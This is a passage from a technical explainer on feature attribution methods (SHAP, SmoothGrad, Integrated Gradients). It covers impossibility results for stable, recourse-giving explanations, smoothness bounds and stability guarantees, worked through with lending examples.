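Either property is easy to get alone. A counterfactual explanation, read as the difference between the approved input and the current one, is always recourse sensitive, and an attribution that never changes is continuous. By the theorem, however, some continuous models have no attribution that is both continuous and recourse sensitive, given three weak assumptions. The utility must depend only on the predictions before and after the move, some prediction must leave the person unsatisfied while another would satisfy her, and the input space must contain a straight line longer than $\delta$ along which people can move. The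 result holds whether people can change everything at once, only a few features at a time, or only in certain directions.

### A proof with one feature

In an example with the model $f(x) = x^2$, everyone wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move $x$ by at most 2. The table shows the most that people at different values of $x$ can raise the output.

| Current $x$ | Best gain from moving down | Best gain from moving up |
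|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8 | 0 |
| −0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |

Moving down by the full 2 units gains $(x - 2)^2 - x^2 = 4 - 4x$, which is at least 1 if $x \le 0.75$. Moving up by 2 units gains $4 + 4x$, which is at least 1 if $x \ge -0.75$. Below −0.75 only moving down works, so a recourse-sensitive attribution must be negative. Above 0.75 only moving up works, so it must be positive. A continuous attribution would therefore have to pass through zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. But zero isn't acceptable there, because moving in either direction works and staying put does not, so no attribution can be both recourse-sensitive and continuous.

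With a reach of $\delta$ and a wanted gain of $\tau$, moving in either direction achieves the gain from any point within $(\delta^2 - \tau)/(2\delta)$ of zero. The model in the general proof has a similar shape, with a low, flat middle and higher values on both sides.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of the input. The gradient of $x^2$ is $2x$ and the perturbations average to zero, so SmoothGrad also gives $2x$. This attribution is continuous, but it is 0 at $x = 0$, even though the person could gain 4 by moving in either direction.

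The failure at zero matters less than what happens near it, since hardly anyone will be exactly at zero. SmoothGrad gives 0.02 to someone at 0.01 and −0.02 to someone at −0.01. These scores are almost equal, so the attribution counts as stable, yet following them would move the two people in opposite directions.

The conflict is clearer if the arrow has to be a step that achieves the gain. Someone at $c$ then has to move down by at least $\sqrt{c^2 + 1} + c$ or up by at least $\sqrt{c^2 + 1} - c$. Wherever the advice switches from down to up, the recommended steps on the two sides therefore differ by at least $2\sqrt{c^2 + 1}$, which is at least 2. Without this requirement, someone could shrink every arrow to a length of 0.001 and satisfy almost any tolerance on the scores without making the advice more consistent.

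Integrated Gradients can fail for a much larger group. Fokkema and colleagues use the model $e^{-x^2}$ with a background of 0, and users who want to lower the output. Suppose someone at $x = 1.5$ wants to halve the output and can move $x$ by 1. Moving up to 2.5 would divide the output by about 55, whereas moving down would raise it. Her attribution is $e^{-2.25} - 1 \approx -0.89$, which points down. It correctly accounts for the difference from the background but gives her the wrong direction to move, as it does for everyone whose $x$ is above 1.

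They also tested several methods on 53 grey-scale profile pictures. Their model squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and accepts the picture if the result is high enough. In one rejected picture, the person and the background were equally bright. The gradient methods scored every pixel 0, SHAP gave a barely visible negative score, and LIME with hand-picked regions gave every pixel a large positive score. None of these scores would help get the picture accepted, because brightening the whole picture leaves the contrast unchanged, while darkening the background would have worked.

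### Escaping from a circle

The conflict between stability and guiding action can persist with two features, even though there are more directions to choose from. Suppose a model rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and accepts everyone else. A counterfactual method sends each rejected user to the nearest point on the circle. Someone at $(0.01, 0)$ goes to $(1, 0)$, while someone at $(-0.01, 0)$ goes to $(-1, 0)$. The users are 0.02 apart, but their recommended steps, $(0.99, 0)$ and $(-0.99, 0)$, are 1.98 apart. At the centre, every direction is equally good, and no choice of direction would make the attribution continuous there.

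Fokkema and colleagues show that whether a method can do better than sending users to the nearest exit depends on how far they can move. If users can move less than 1, those near the centre can't get out, so the arrows can shrink smoothly to zero there. If they can move 2 or more, everyone inside can leave in any direction, so the method can point everyone right. That advice is stable, but a user at $(-0.99, 0)$ would have to travel 1.99 units when a step of 0.01 to the left would be enough.

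For a reach between 1 and 2, no continuous method exists. Users near the edge can still leave in many directions, but they can't cross the whole circle, so no arrow near the edge can point straight back through the centre. By the Poincaré–Bohl theorem, a continuous set of arrows with this property must include one of length zero somewhere inside the circle, which is a failure because everyone inside has a way out.

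The same calculation applies to a rejected gap between two approved ranges of one feature. The conflict arises when the most people can change the feature is at least half the width of the gap but less than its full width. The earlier applicant with a credit utilisation of 0.99 faced such a gap, between 0.504 and 0.651. Consider people with the same file but a utilisation inside the gap, who can change it by at most 0.1. To be approved, those below 0.551 have to lower it, those above 0.604 have to raise it, and those in between can do either. No continuous attribution for utilisation can guide them all. If they could change it by 0.15, the lender could tell all of them to lower it.

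### When the approved region is convex

The conflict disappears if the approved region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs contains only approved inputs. Every rejected person then has exactly one nearest approved input. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the step to it is both recourse sensitive and continuous, provided nothing else constrains what people can change. By a standard result in geometry, the steps recommended to two people also never differ by more than their inputs do.

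The linear model $2s + i$ with a threshold of 8 meets this condition. For the applicant with savings of 1 and income of 3, the nearest approved input requires 1.2 more savings and 0.6 more income. An applicant with savings of 1.1 and the same income needs 1.12 more savings and 0.56 more income. The applicants are 0.1 apart, and their required changes are less than 0.09 apart.

The product model $s \times i$ also meets this condition as long as savings and income are positive, because the region above the curve $s \times i = 8$ is then convex. The interaction that makes SHAP values shift in this model therefore doesn't rule out stable advice.

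Convexity is still a strict condition. It rules out the utilisation gap, and nothing usually ensures that a flexible model such as a neural network satisfies it. Constraints can also break convexity. A more general theorem allows constraints that differ between people, but it requires that a person's successful options change gradually from one input to the next and that only one of them is nearest.

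### One change at a time

Whether an attribution can be both stable and a guide to action depends heavily on the limits on what people can change. Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition for the case where each person can change only one feature. It involves sorting everyone who has a successful option into groups. Each feature has one group for people who should raise it and another for people who should lower it, and a final group is for people who can stay where they are. Each person must be in a group whose advice works for her. A continuous, recourse-sensitive attribution exists exactly when there is a way to sort people so that nobody in a group for raising or lowering a feature also belongs to another group or sits on its edge.

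In the $x^2$ example this is impossible because the "down" and "up" groups have to meet somewhere. With several features, groups that change different features must also stay apart, which creates a new kind of conflict.

To see this in the product model, let the threshold be 8 again, and suppose applicants can raise either savings or income by up to 2, but not both. The table compares three applicants, and the last column gives each applicant's nearest approved input if they could change both features.

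| Savings, income | Score with 2 more savings | Score with 2 more income | Nearest joint change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 9 | 5 | +1.17, +0.69 |
| 2, 2 | 8 | 8 | +0.83, +0.83 |
| 3, 1 | 5 | 9 | +0.69, +1.17 |

We can move gradually from the applicant in the top row to the one in the bottom row while keeping the total of savings and income at 4. Until savings reaches 2, only more savings will work, so the arrow has to point purely towards savings. After that, only more income works, so it has to point purely towards income. To turn gradually from one to the other, the arrow would have to change both features along the way or shrink to zero, and both are forbidden here. The joint changes in the last column avoid this problem because they shift smoothly from mostly savings to mostly income.

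A letter that names one feature to work on is therefore more likely to be unstable than one that recommends a combination. But a combination is harder for the applicant, who has to improve two things at once, and someone whose income is fixed can't use it.

### Other ways out

A lender could list several options instead of choosing one. In the $x^2$ example, people between −0.75 and 0.75 would learn that they can move either way, and everyone else would get the one direction that works. Fokkema and colleagues suggest this approach but don't prove when it succeeds. The list still changes suddenly at −0.75, where moving up by 2 first becomes enough. This is much less troubling than a reversal, since moving down stays on the list and neighbours always share at least one option. The applicant has to read a longer letter and choose for herself, but she probably knows better than the lender which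 option suits her.

Another possibility is to explain the decision in terms of different features. The circle model is linear in the squares of its two features, so a stable explanation could be "move away from the centre in whatever way you like". For the profile pictures, "increase the contrast" would be good advice, because people know how to do that. This works only if the person understands the new feature, so a composite score that the lender invented would not help. Even with a feature she understands, she still has to choose the specific change.

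The lender could also accept that its advice will jump in some places. Under mild conditions, counterfactual explanations jump only where the nearest successful input isn't unique, and these places have zero volume when the goal is to cross a fixed approval threshold without constraints. But as Fokkema and colleagues point out, everyone close to such a place has a neighbour with very different advice. If rejected users were spread evenly over the circle, 1% of them would be within 0.1 of the centre. With a more complicated model the share could be far higher, and in extreme cases everyone is close to a jump.

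Excluding the awkward inputs doesn't help either. One of the paper's positive examples is the model $e^{b\|x\|}$ for users who want to double the output, with the origin removed from the input space. If $b = \ln 2$, each user has to move one unit straight outwards. The attribution is continuous wherever it is defined, so it meets the requirement. But users at $(0.01, 0)$ and $(-0.01, 0)$ still get opposite attributions, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Continuity is useful for proving impossibility results, but a method that achieves it may still treat similar people very differently.

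Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse before stability if someone has to choose. That seems right for a rejected applicant, because advice that fails is worse than advice that differs from her neighbour's. But *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2024) concludes that recourse as currently conceived isn't reliably beneficial and may do harm at the level of the whole system.

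### How little a complete score reveals

The conflict described so far affects every attribution method, but only for certain models and applicants. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a theorem that holds for every applicant but covers only methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

Linearity here is a condition on additive models. If $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the score of feature $j$ must be the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Completeness then determines that score, because a model with one feature has only one score to account for the whole gap:

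$$\phi_j(x) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(B_j)\big],$$

where $B_j$ is the feature's value for a random member of the background. The score depends on the output at the applicant's own value and on the average output over the background. It contains no information about whether the output rises or falls just next to her.

Our applicant's scores come from the linear model $2s + i$, with background savings of 3. Suppose we replace the term $2s$ with a function that equals $4 - 2s$ up to savings of 1.5 and then rises in a straight line to 6 at savings of 3. The new term is still 2 at her savings of 1 and 6 at the background's savings of 3, so her prediction and scores do not change. But saving 0.5 more would raise her prediction by one point under the original model and lower it by one point under the new one. Nobody could tell from her attribution which model the lender uses.

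The proof generalises this trick. If part of the background lies outside the neighbourhood of the applicant's value, adjusting the model's slope there can give the feature any chosen score, whatever the model's behaviour within the neighbourhood. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the adjusted model, as it is for reasonably large neural networks built from piecewise linear units.

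Bilodeau and colleagues state the conclusion in terms of a test in which the user sees the attribution and decides, possibly with some randomness, whether raising the feature would give a higher average output than lowering it. The user has one worst-case probability of answering correctly among models for which raising is better, and another among models for which it isn't. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, a maximum that a coin toss already reaches with one half for each.

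This means that SHAP scores alone provide no guarantee, however cleverly someone interprets them. It doesn't mean SHAP is wrong half the time. A user who knows something else about the model, for example that more savings never lowers the output, isn't just guessing. The size of the step matters too. In an additive model, the scores can mislead when a change stops short of the background level or goes past it. If our applicant raises her savings to the background level of 3, she gains 4 points under both models, as her score suggests.

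A plain gradient can show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature, which complete and linear methods can't guarantee. But it gives no guarantee about larger changes.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is wrong to describe the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* treats completeness as too restrictive and keeps only linearity. This theorem does not apply to a method built that way, but the one by Fokkema and colleagues does.

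### Average cases and experiments

A worst-case result could depend on contrived models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study the average case. They explain the prediction at $x = 1$ for models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the background data $X$ has mean 0 and the mean of $X^n$ is between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models. For example, when $a = 1$, $n = 2$ and the mean of $X^2$ is 0.6, the slope is 1 but the score is −0.6.

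They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples per network. To determine whether raising a feature increased the output, they varied the feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and compared the average output above the original value with the average below it. The test predicted an increase if the feature's attribution was above a cutoff, and they tried 40 cutoffs.

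SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simple enough for local slopes to be informative.

However, this seems to be an unfair test of SHAP. With a cutoff of zero, we would conclude from our applicant's negative savings score that she should save less. For a linear model, this rule gives the wrong answer for everyone below the background average, often about half of people. Dividing each score by the feature's signed difference from the background average would fix that.

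One result from Bilodeau and colleagues fits this explanation. Integrated Gradients generally did better with a background of minimum feature values than with one of average values. No one's feature values fall below the minimum, so with that background the score has the same sign as the average slope. The poor results therefore probably reflect both the scores and the rule for reading them. Bilodeau and colleagues defend the rule by citing published work that uses attributions this way, so the experiment is a fair warning about a common practice. The theorem covers every way of reading the scores, so it doesn't depend on this rule.

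### Asking the model directly

The proposed remedy is to query the model directly instead of using attributions. To find out what happens if an applicant saves more, a user can enter higher savings and look at the output.

They calculate how many queries this takes for a model whose output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in a feature. Suppose the question is whether the output ever rises by $\varepsilon$ or more when a feature goes up by at most $\delta$. Each randomly placed query has a chance of about $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of detecting such a rise, so $n$ queries detect it with probability

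$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and they never raise a false alarm if the output doesn't change. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each query has a 40% chance and five queries are enough for 92%.

Detection takes far more queries when features can change together. With ten features, the chance per query falls to $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000, and a 90% detection rate takes roughly 22,000 queries. This estimate is optimistic because the formula assumes that the rise happens well inside the range. If the output peaks at the end of the range, only half of the relevant stretch is within reach, so the chance for one feature is 20% instead of 40%. With ten features, the user could then need more than 20 million queries.

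Lenders often have an easier problem because real constraints rule out most changes. For the 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor, seven queries cover everything she could change. Queries don't resolve the conflict between stability and advice, though, because they show which options work without choosing one. If different options work for two neighbours, a lender that recommends a single option to each still has to change its recommendation somewhere between them.

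### How often applicants would meet the conflict

Neither theorem shows how many people are affected. Fokkema and colleagues expect trouble with most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks and even linear models with one squared feature. They base this on the shapes such models can take, and didn't count how many applicants in a real dataset are close to a point where the advice has to switch. A model can have such points where there are no applicants.

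A lender could estimate how often this happens with its own model. For each rejected applicant, it would find the options that work and look for a similar applicant who shares none of them. The lender could handle such pairs individually if they are rare, but if they are common, the model may be unsuitable for decisions that people are supposed to respond to. The gap in credit utilisation shows that the necessary shape can occur in a model fitted to real lending data, but one gap is little evidence of how many people fall into it.

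The theorem by Fokkema and colleagues also does not directly cover explanations that give no direction, such as a rejection letter that only names a factor, or a responsiveness score. In the $x^2$ example, the share of changes of up to 2 that achieve the wanted gain is 50% at $x = 0$ and about 40% at both −1 and 1, and it varies continuously in between. The score is stable and never zero, so everyone can correctly infer from it that changing $x$ can help. But the people at −1 and 1 get the same score, although the first has to decrease $x$ and the second has to increase it.

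## How smooth a model must be for its attributions to be stable

The people at −1 and 1 need opposite advice because the slope of $x^2$ rises from −2 to 2 between them. If a model's slopes change only slowly, people close together get similar gradient attributions. How slowly the slopes must change depends on how far people move.

### The basic bound

Suppose a model's gradient has a Lipschitz constant $L$, so it never changes by more than $L$ for each unit of movement. An action $a$ of length $r$ can then change the gradient by at most $L$ times $r$:

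$$\|\nabla f(x+a) - \nabla f(x)\| \le L\,\|a\| = Lr.$$

For a model with second derivatives, $L$ comes from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of those derivatives, which describes how each slope responds to each feature. Adding up these responses along the action gives the total change:

$$\nabla f(x+a) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(x+ta)\,a\,dt.$$

If the Hessian never stretches a vector by more than a factor of $L$, this integral can't be longer than $Lr$.

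The linear model $2s + i$ has $L = 0$, so its gradient never changes. The product model $s \times i$ has $L = 1$. Raising savings by 2 moved its gradient from $(3, 1)$ to $(3, 3)$, a change of 2, the most the bound allows.

In a model with $L = 0.5$, a perturbation of length 0.01 can change the gradient by at most 0.005, but an action of length 4 can change it by up to 2. If the applicant's gradient has a length of 1.5, every one of her scores could change sign without violating the bound. A model's attributions can therefore be stable under tiny perturbations but not under feasible actions.

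The bound implies that the change stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for all actions up to length $r$ if $L \le \varepsilon/r$. For example, it guarantees that a score of 1 keeps its sign over an action of length 4 only if $L$ is below 0.25. The bound covers the worst case, so a model with a larger $L$ may still be stable for the actions that people actually take.

### Curvature and kinks

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how much explanations can change when the model's slopes change fast. For each of six explanation methods, they took 100 random photographs and searched for barely visible changes that would give each photograph the explanation of a different one. For example, a picture of a dog was given the explanation of a picture of a cat. The network's predicted class never changed, and its output typically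 moved by only about 0.001.

Their account of why this works is geometric. All inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. A perturbation that keeps the output constant moves along this contour, so the direction of the gradient can change quickly only if the contour bends sharply. If $n(x)$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two inputs on the same contour

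$$\|n(x') - n(x)\| \le \kappa\, d(x, x'),$$

where $\kappa$ is the contour's greatest curvature and $d$ is the distance along it.

In the product model, the applicants with savings and income of $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$ both get a prediction of 3, so they are on the same contour. Their scaled gradients are about $(0.95, 0.32)$ and $(0.32, 0.95)$, which are 0.89 apart. The contour between them is 2.96 long and its curvature is at most 0.41, so the bound on this distance is about 1.21. Two applicants can be close in a straight line but far apart along a winding contour, and then their explanations may differ a lot. An action that gets an applicant a loan moves her off the contour, so the basic bound is the relevant one.

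Many neural networks have no finite $L$ because they are built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$ for a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs. The network's output is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, so its gradient is constant within each piece but jumps at the kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU with a rounded version called softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Its slope changes fastest at $z = 0$, where the ReLU has its kink, and the rate there is $\beta/4$.

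| Unit | Fastest change in slope | Slope at $z = -0.5$ | Slope at $z = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | unlimited | 0 | 1 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 2.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the curvature of a softplus network's contours is at most proportional to $\beta$, provided the gradient doesn't get too close to zero. A smaller $\beta$ thus gives a stronger guarantee, but it also makes the network differ more from the original. In the table, the slopes on the two sides of the kink are much more similar with $\beta = 1$ than in the original network.

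Tree ensembles are harder still, because a decision tree gives the same output to everyone in a box-shaped region and the output jumps at the edges. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so it is perfectly stable but gives an applicant no information. SHAP scores for trees are useful, but they jump too. Suppose a tree adds 4 points once savings reach 2, and the background has savings of 3. An applicant with savings of 1.99 gets −4 for savings, while one with 2.00 gets 0. Averaging 100 trees that split at different points replaces this jump with 100 jumps of 0.04. The smaller jumps are much better in practice, but the Lipschitz ratio at each one is still unbounded. For trees, it makes more sense to measure how much the scores change over a step of realistic size.

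### SHAP needs less smoothness

SHAP values come from a model's outputs, so a kink in the slope doesn't make them jump. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, study SHAP, LIME and other methods that remove features and record how the output changes. For these methods it is enough to limit the steepness of the model itself:

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le K\,\|x' - x\|.$$

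A ReLU network meets this condition, because its slopes are bounded even though they jump. A tree doesn't.

The bound for SHAP follows from its formula. Each SHAP value is an average of differences $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$. If removed features take background values, an action of length $r$ changes each of the two outputs by at most $Kr$, so it changes the difference, and also the average, by at most $2Kr$. With $d$ features, the whole list of scores satisfies

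$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\,K r.$$

The linear model $2s + i$ has $K = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. For the applicant who raises her savings by 2, the bound is about 12.6, but her SHAP values changed by only 4. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often too loose, because they use the steepest slope anywhere in the model.

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ weakens the guarantee as the number of features grows. With ten features, SHAP's bound is $6.3Kr$. The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, averages a feature's contribution over all sets of the other features with equal weight. Combining two of Lin and colleagues' results limits its change to $2Kr$, however many features there are. But Banzhaf values aren't complete, and among the complete methods Lin and colleagues consider, the Shapley value is the most robust on the measure that favours Banzhaf.

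The bound also depends on how features are removed. The version above holds for a fixed background and for marginal SHAP. In conditional SHAP, a change in an applicant's savings also changes the group she is compared with, so Lin and colleagues replace $K$ with $K + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of the output and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the missing features can change as the known ones change.

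$M$ has an explicit formula when the features are normally distributed. For two standardized features with correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes $M = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{2\rho/(1-\rho^2)}$. The table assumes $K = 1$ and model outputs between 0 and 1.

| Correlation | $M$ | $K + 2BM$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 2.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 4.08 |
| 0.99 | 4.99 | 10.97 |

The bound is infinite at perfect correlation. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, the actual changes were still finite there, but larger than with the other two ways of removing features.

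Conditional scores are more stable than marginal ones when the model changes and the person doesn't. Lin and colleagues compared two logistic regressions with weights $(5, 0, 3, 1)$ and $(0, 5, 3, 1)$ on data where the first two features are always equal, so both models make the same predictions for every realistic input. Their conditional SHAP values were nearly identical, whereas their marginal ones could be very different. No single way of removing features gives the most stable scores both when the model changes and when the person does.

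### Smoothing the explanation

A lender with an unstable explanation could leave the model alone and smooth only the scores. One way is SmoothGrad. With $N$ copies of the input and random noise $\varepsilon_k$, its scores are

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k).$$

With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a different model, which averages $f$ over the noise and so has no kinks. For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad with suitable noise gives the same scores as replacing the ReLU with softplus. For deeper networks, the two methods produce similar-looking maps. Softplus takes less computation because it needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

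Both methods made explanations considerably harder to manipulate, but there are other options. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* found that neither SmoothGrad nor the paper's own variant, which averages over uniform noise, was best on every measure.

Smoothing the explanation doesn't reduce accuracy, because the lender's predictions don't change. It does make the explanation less faithful to the model, and this loss grows with the length of the action. Suppose savings have no effect on the output below 2 and raise it by 1 per unit above 2, and an applicant increases her savings from 1 to 3. The slope changes from 0 to 1. Limiting the change in her attribution score to 0.2 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 3.95, nearly twice the length of her step. Her score is then 0.4 before the action and 0.6 after it, so each score is 0.4 away from the slope at her own input.

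That isn't necessarily bad for her. Saving 2 more raises her output by 1, an average of 0.5 per unit, so the smoothed score of 0.4 predicts this step's effect much better than the slope of 0 does. A smoothed score can be less faithful to the model near the applicant but more useful over the distance she plans to move. It can still fail to give recourse, as it does at the bottom of $x^2$.

### Smoothing the model

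The lender could instead train a smoother model, so that the scores accurately describe the model that makes the decisions. One simple way is weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) contains a proof that the sizes of the weights limit the size of the Hessian. In a network with three layers whose weight matrices all have size $w$, and whose units have slopes of at most 1, the bound is proportional to

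$$w^4 + w^5 + w^6.$$

Reducing $w$ from 2 to 1.8 lowers this sum from 112 to about 63, so making the weights 10% smaller makes the bound 43% smaller. The bound still applies only to models with rounded units such as softplus. Lin and colleagues found that weight decay also made SHAP values more stable in tests that included wine-quality data and images of handwritten digits.

Other methods penalize curvature directly. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) introduces Smooth Surface Regularization, which *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) describes as penalizing the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. The latter paper also proposes a training method meant to keep the ranking of features stable. This goal is more relevant to rejection letters, because the short list of reasons in a letter depends on the ranking.

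A smoother model may fit the world less well. Suppose people with savings below 2 never repay and everyone else always does. A model with $L = 0.5$ needs at least 2.83 units of savings to move its prediction from 0 to 1, because its slope must rise and fall gradually. If applicants are spread evenly over that range, this transition misstates their chance of repaying by 17 percentage points on average. Every decision would still be right with a threshold of one half.

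Smoothing makes the decisions worse when the real pattern is narrow. Suppose a small group of good borrowers has bad ones on either side. To approve anyone in the group while predicting 0 for the people around it, the same model needs a range at least 4 units wide. If the range is narrower, the lender has to reject good borrowers or score some of the bad ones too high. But if the pattern is an accident of the data, as the 24-year-old's odd rejection at one loan probably was, smoothing it away could improve both the decisions and the advice.

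### Stable when more features appear

Some papers use "stability" for a different property. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) treat an explanation as a set of selected features, such as the quarter of an image with the highest SHAP scores. They run the model with all other features set to zero. The set is stable if revealing any of the hidden features leaves the prediction unchanged. In one of their examples, a network correctly classifies a goldfish from the selected patches but predicts an axolotl when one more patch is revealed.

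Checking this property directly is infeasible for most images. If 16 of 64 patches are selected, there are $2^{48}$ ways to reveal the others, or about 280 trillion. Xue and colleagues therefore use a weaker property: a set is hard stable with radius $r$ if revealing up to $r$ more features never changes the prediction.

They guarantee this by smoothing the model. Their method hides features at random, keeping each one with probability $\lambda$, and averages the predictions over many such masks. Revealing one more feature makes a difference only in the masks that keep it, so it can change a class's average probability by at most $\lambda$. If the two most likely classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ when the model sees only the selected features, the prediction is safe up to a radius of

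$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}.$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 1/2$ the radius is 0.7, which doesn't cover even one feature. If the probabilities stay the same, the radius covers one feature with $\lambda = 1/4$ and two with $\lambda = 1/8$. No $\lambda$ above one half can guarantee anything, because the difference between two probabilities is at most 1, so the radius is always less than 1.

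With $\lambda = 1/8$, the network receives on average only 8 of the 64 patches at a time, so its accuracy falls. Xue and colleagues call the loss small, although ResNet50, an older image network, lost much more accuracy than the transformers they tested. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which shares two of its authors with the earlier three-author paper, describes the trade-off as severe. The guarantees are also very conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for features that would change the prediction, they often had to alter as much as half of the image before it changed.

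Jin and colleagues propose soft stability, which measures how often the prediction survives. The stability rate is the share of all ways to reveal up to $r$ more features that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate it, they reveal random sets and count. This works with any model. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of random sets is at least

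$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, 738 sets are enough, regardless of the number of features.

Explanations that look alike can have different stability rates. DebugML, a blog that presents the same work, shows an image for which LIME and SHAP select similar patches. At a radius of 2, LIME's selection has a stability rate of 0.37 and SHAP's has 0.76. Across the image models, LIME and SHAP had higher rates than the gradient-based methods, and random selections had the lowest. The differences were less clear for a language model. Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least one half, generally raised the rates with little loss of accuracy.

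Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify hard stability, which requires that no possible set of added patches change the prediction. That name seems too strong for the result. If 59 random sets all preserve the prediction, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the possible sets would change it. Their images have 196 patches. If 49 are selected, there are 10,879 ways to reveal up to two more, so more than 500 of them could still change the prediction.

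Neither version is much use to a rejected applicant. Under the linear model $2s + i$, the applicant with savings of 1 and income of 3 scores 5, or 0 with both features set to zero. The lender requires 8, so it rejects her whichever features it sees, and every selection of features is stable, even an empty one. Revealing a feature also differs from taking an action, which changes the feature's value. If she saves 2 more, the lender approves her, but she couldn't have predicted this from the stability of the old selection.

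### Does stability belong to the model?

Lin and colleagues conclude that attribution robustness "in some sense reduces to model robustness". The attribution method also affects their bounds, but no meaningful method can make its factor arbitrarily small, so the main way to increase stability is to improve the model. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that a claim about a model's stability is valid in general only if it holds for several attribution methods.

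Their evidence comes from three image networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's explanations at epoch 8, early in training, with those at epoch 19, using the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs. They scored each pair of explanations by dividing the area that both highlight by the area that at least one highlights. Both attribution methods they used, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, rely on gradients at a late layer of the network.

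| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Only the top two networks swap places, although Elangovan and Ting describe this as a complete reversal. ResNet is last under both methods, which suggests that stability depends partly on the model.

Even the swap depends on one class, tuberculosis. The averages give rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, with 141 of the 3,354 test images, counts for more than half of each score. If we drop it and keep the other weights in proportion, DenseNet leads under both methods, by 0.79 to 0.78 with LayerCAM and by 0.77 to 0.59 with Grad-CAM++. Within individual classes, the leader changes between methods only for pneumonia. The paper also compares the two networks under LayerCAM without weighting, and rates the difference of 0.019 as negligible.

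The networks differ in how much their scores depend on the method, which is better evidence that model and method interact, even without a reversal. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3 falls from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet barely changes, from 0.825 to 0.818. Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that DenseNet's dense connections make it more consistent, but this explanation is much less secure because they tested only one network of each type. They still recommend choosing architectures on this basis.

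Their experiment also measures a different kind of stability from the bounds above. The images stayed the same and the networks' weights changed, so the results don't show how explanations respond when a person's features change.

Two simple models are enough to prove the weaker claim that stability under changes in a person's features isn't a property of the model alone. Suppose one model is $10s$ and the other is $\max(0, s - 2)$, where $s$ is savings, and savings rise from 1.9 to 2.1. The first model's gradient stays at 10, while the second's jumps from 0 to 1. With a fixed background, the SHAP value for savings changes by 2 in the first model and by only 0.1 in the second. The first model is therefore more stable for gradients and the second is more stable for SHAP, because gradients are stable when a model's slopes change slowly, while SHAP values are stable when its slopes aren't steep.

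Elangovan and Ting want regulators to require makers of medical AI to name the attribution method they used and to validate it again if they change it. That seems sensible for lenders too. A lender that claims its explanations are stable should also say how large a change in an applicant's features it tested, since explanations that are stable under a change of 0.01 can be unstable under a change of 4.

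## What a model must satisfy before an attribution can be read as advice

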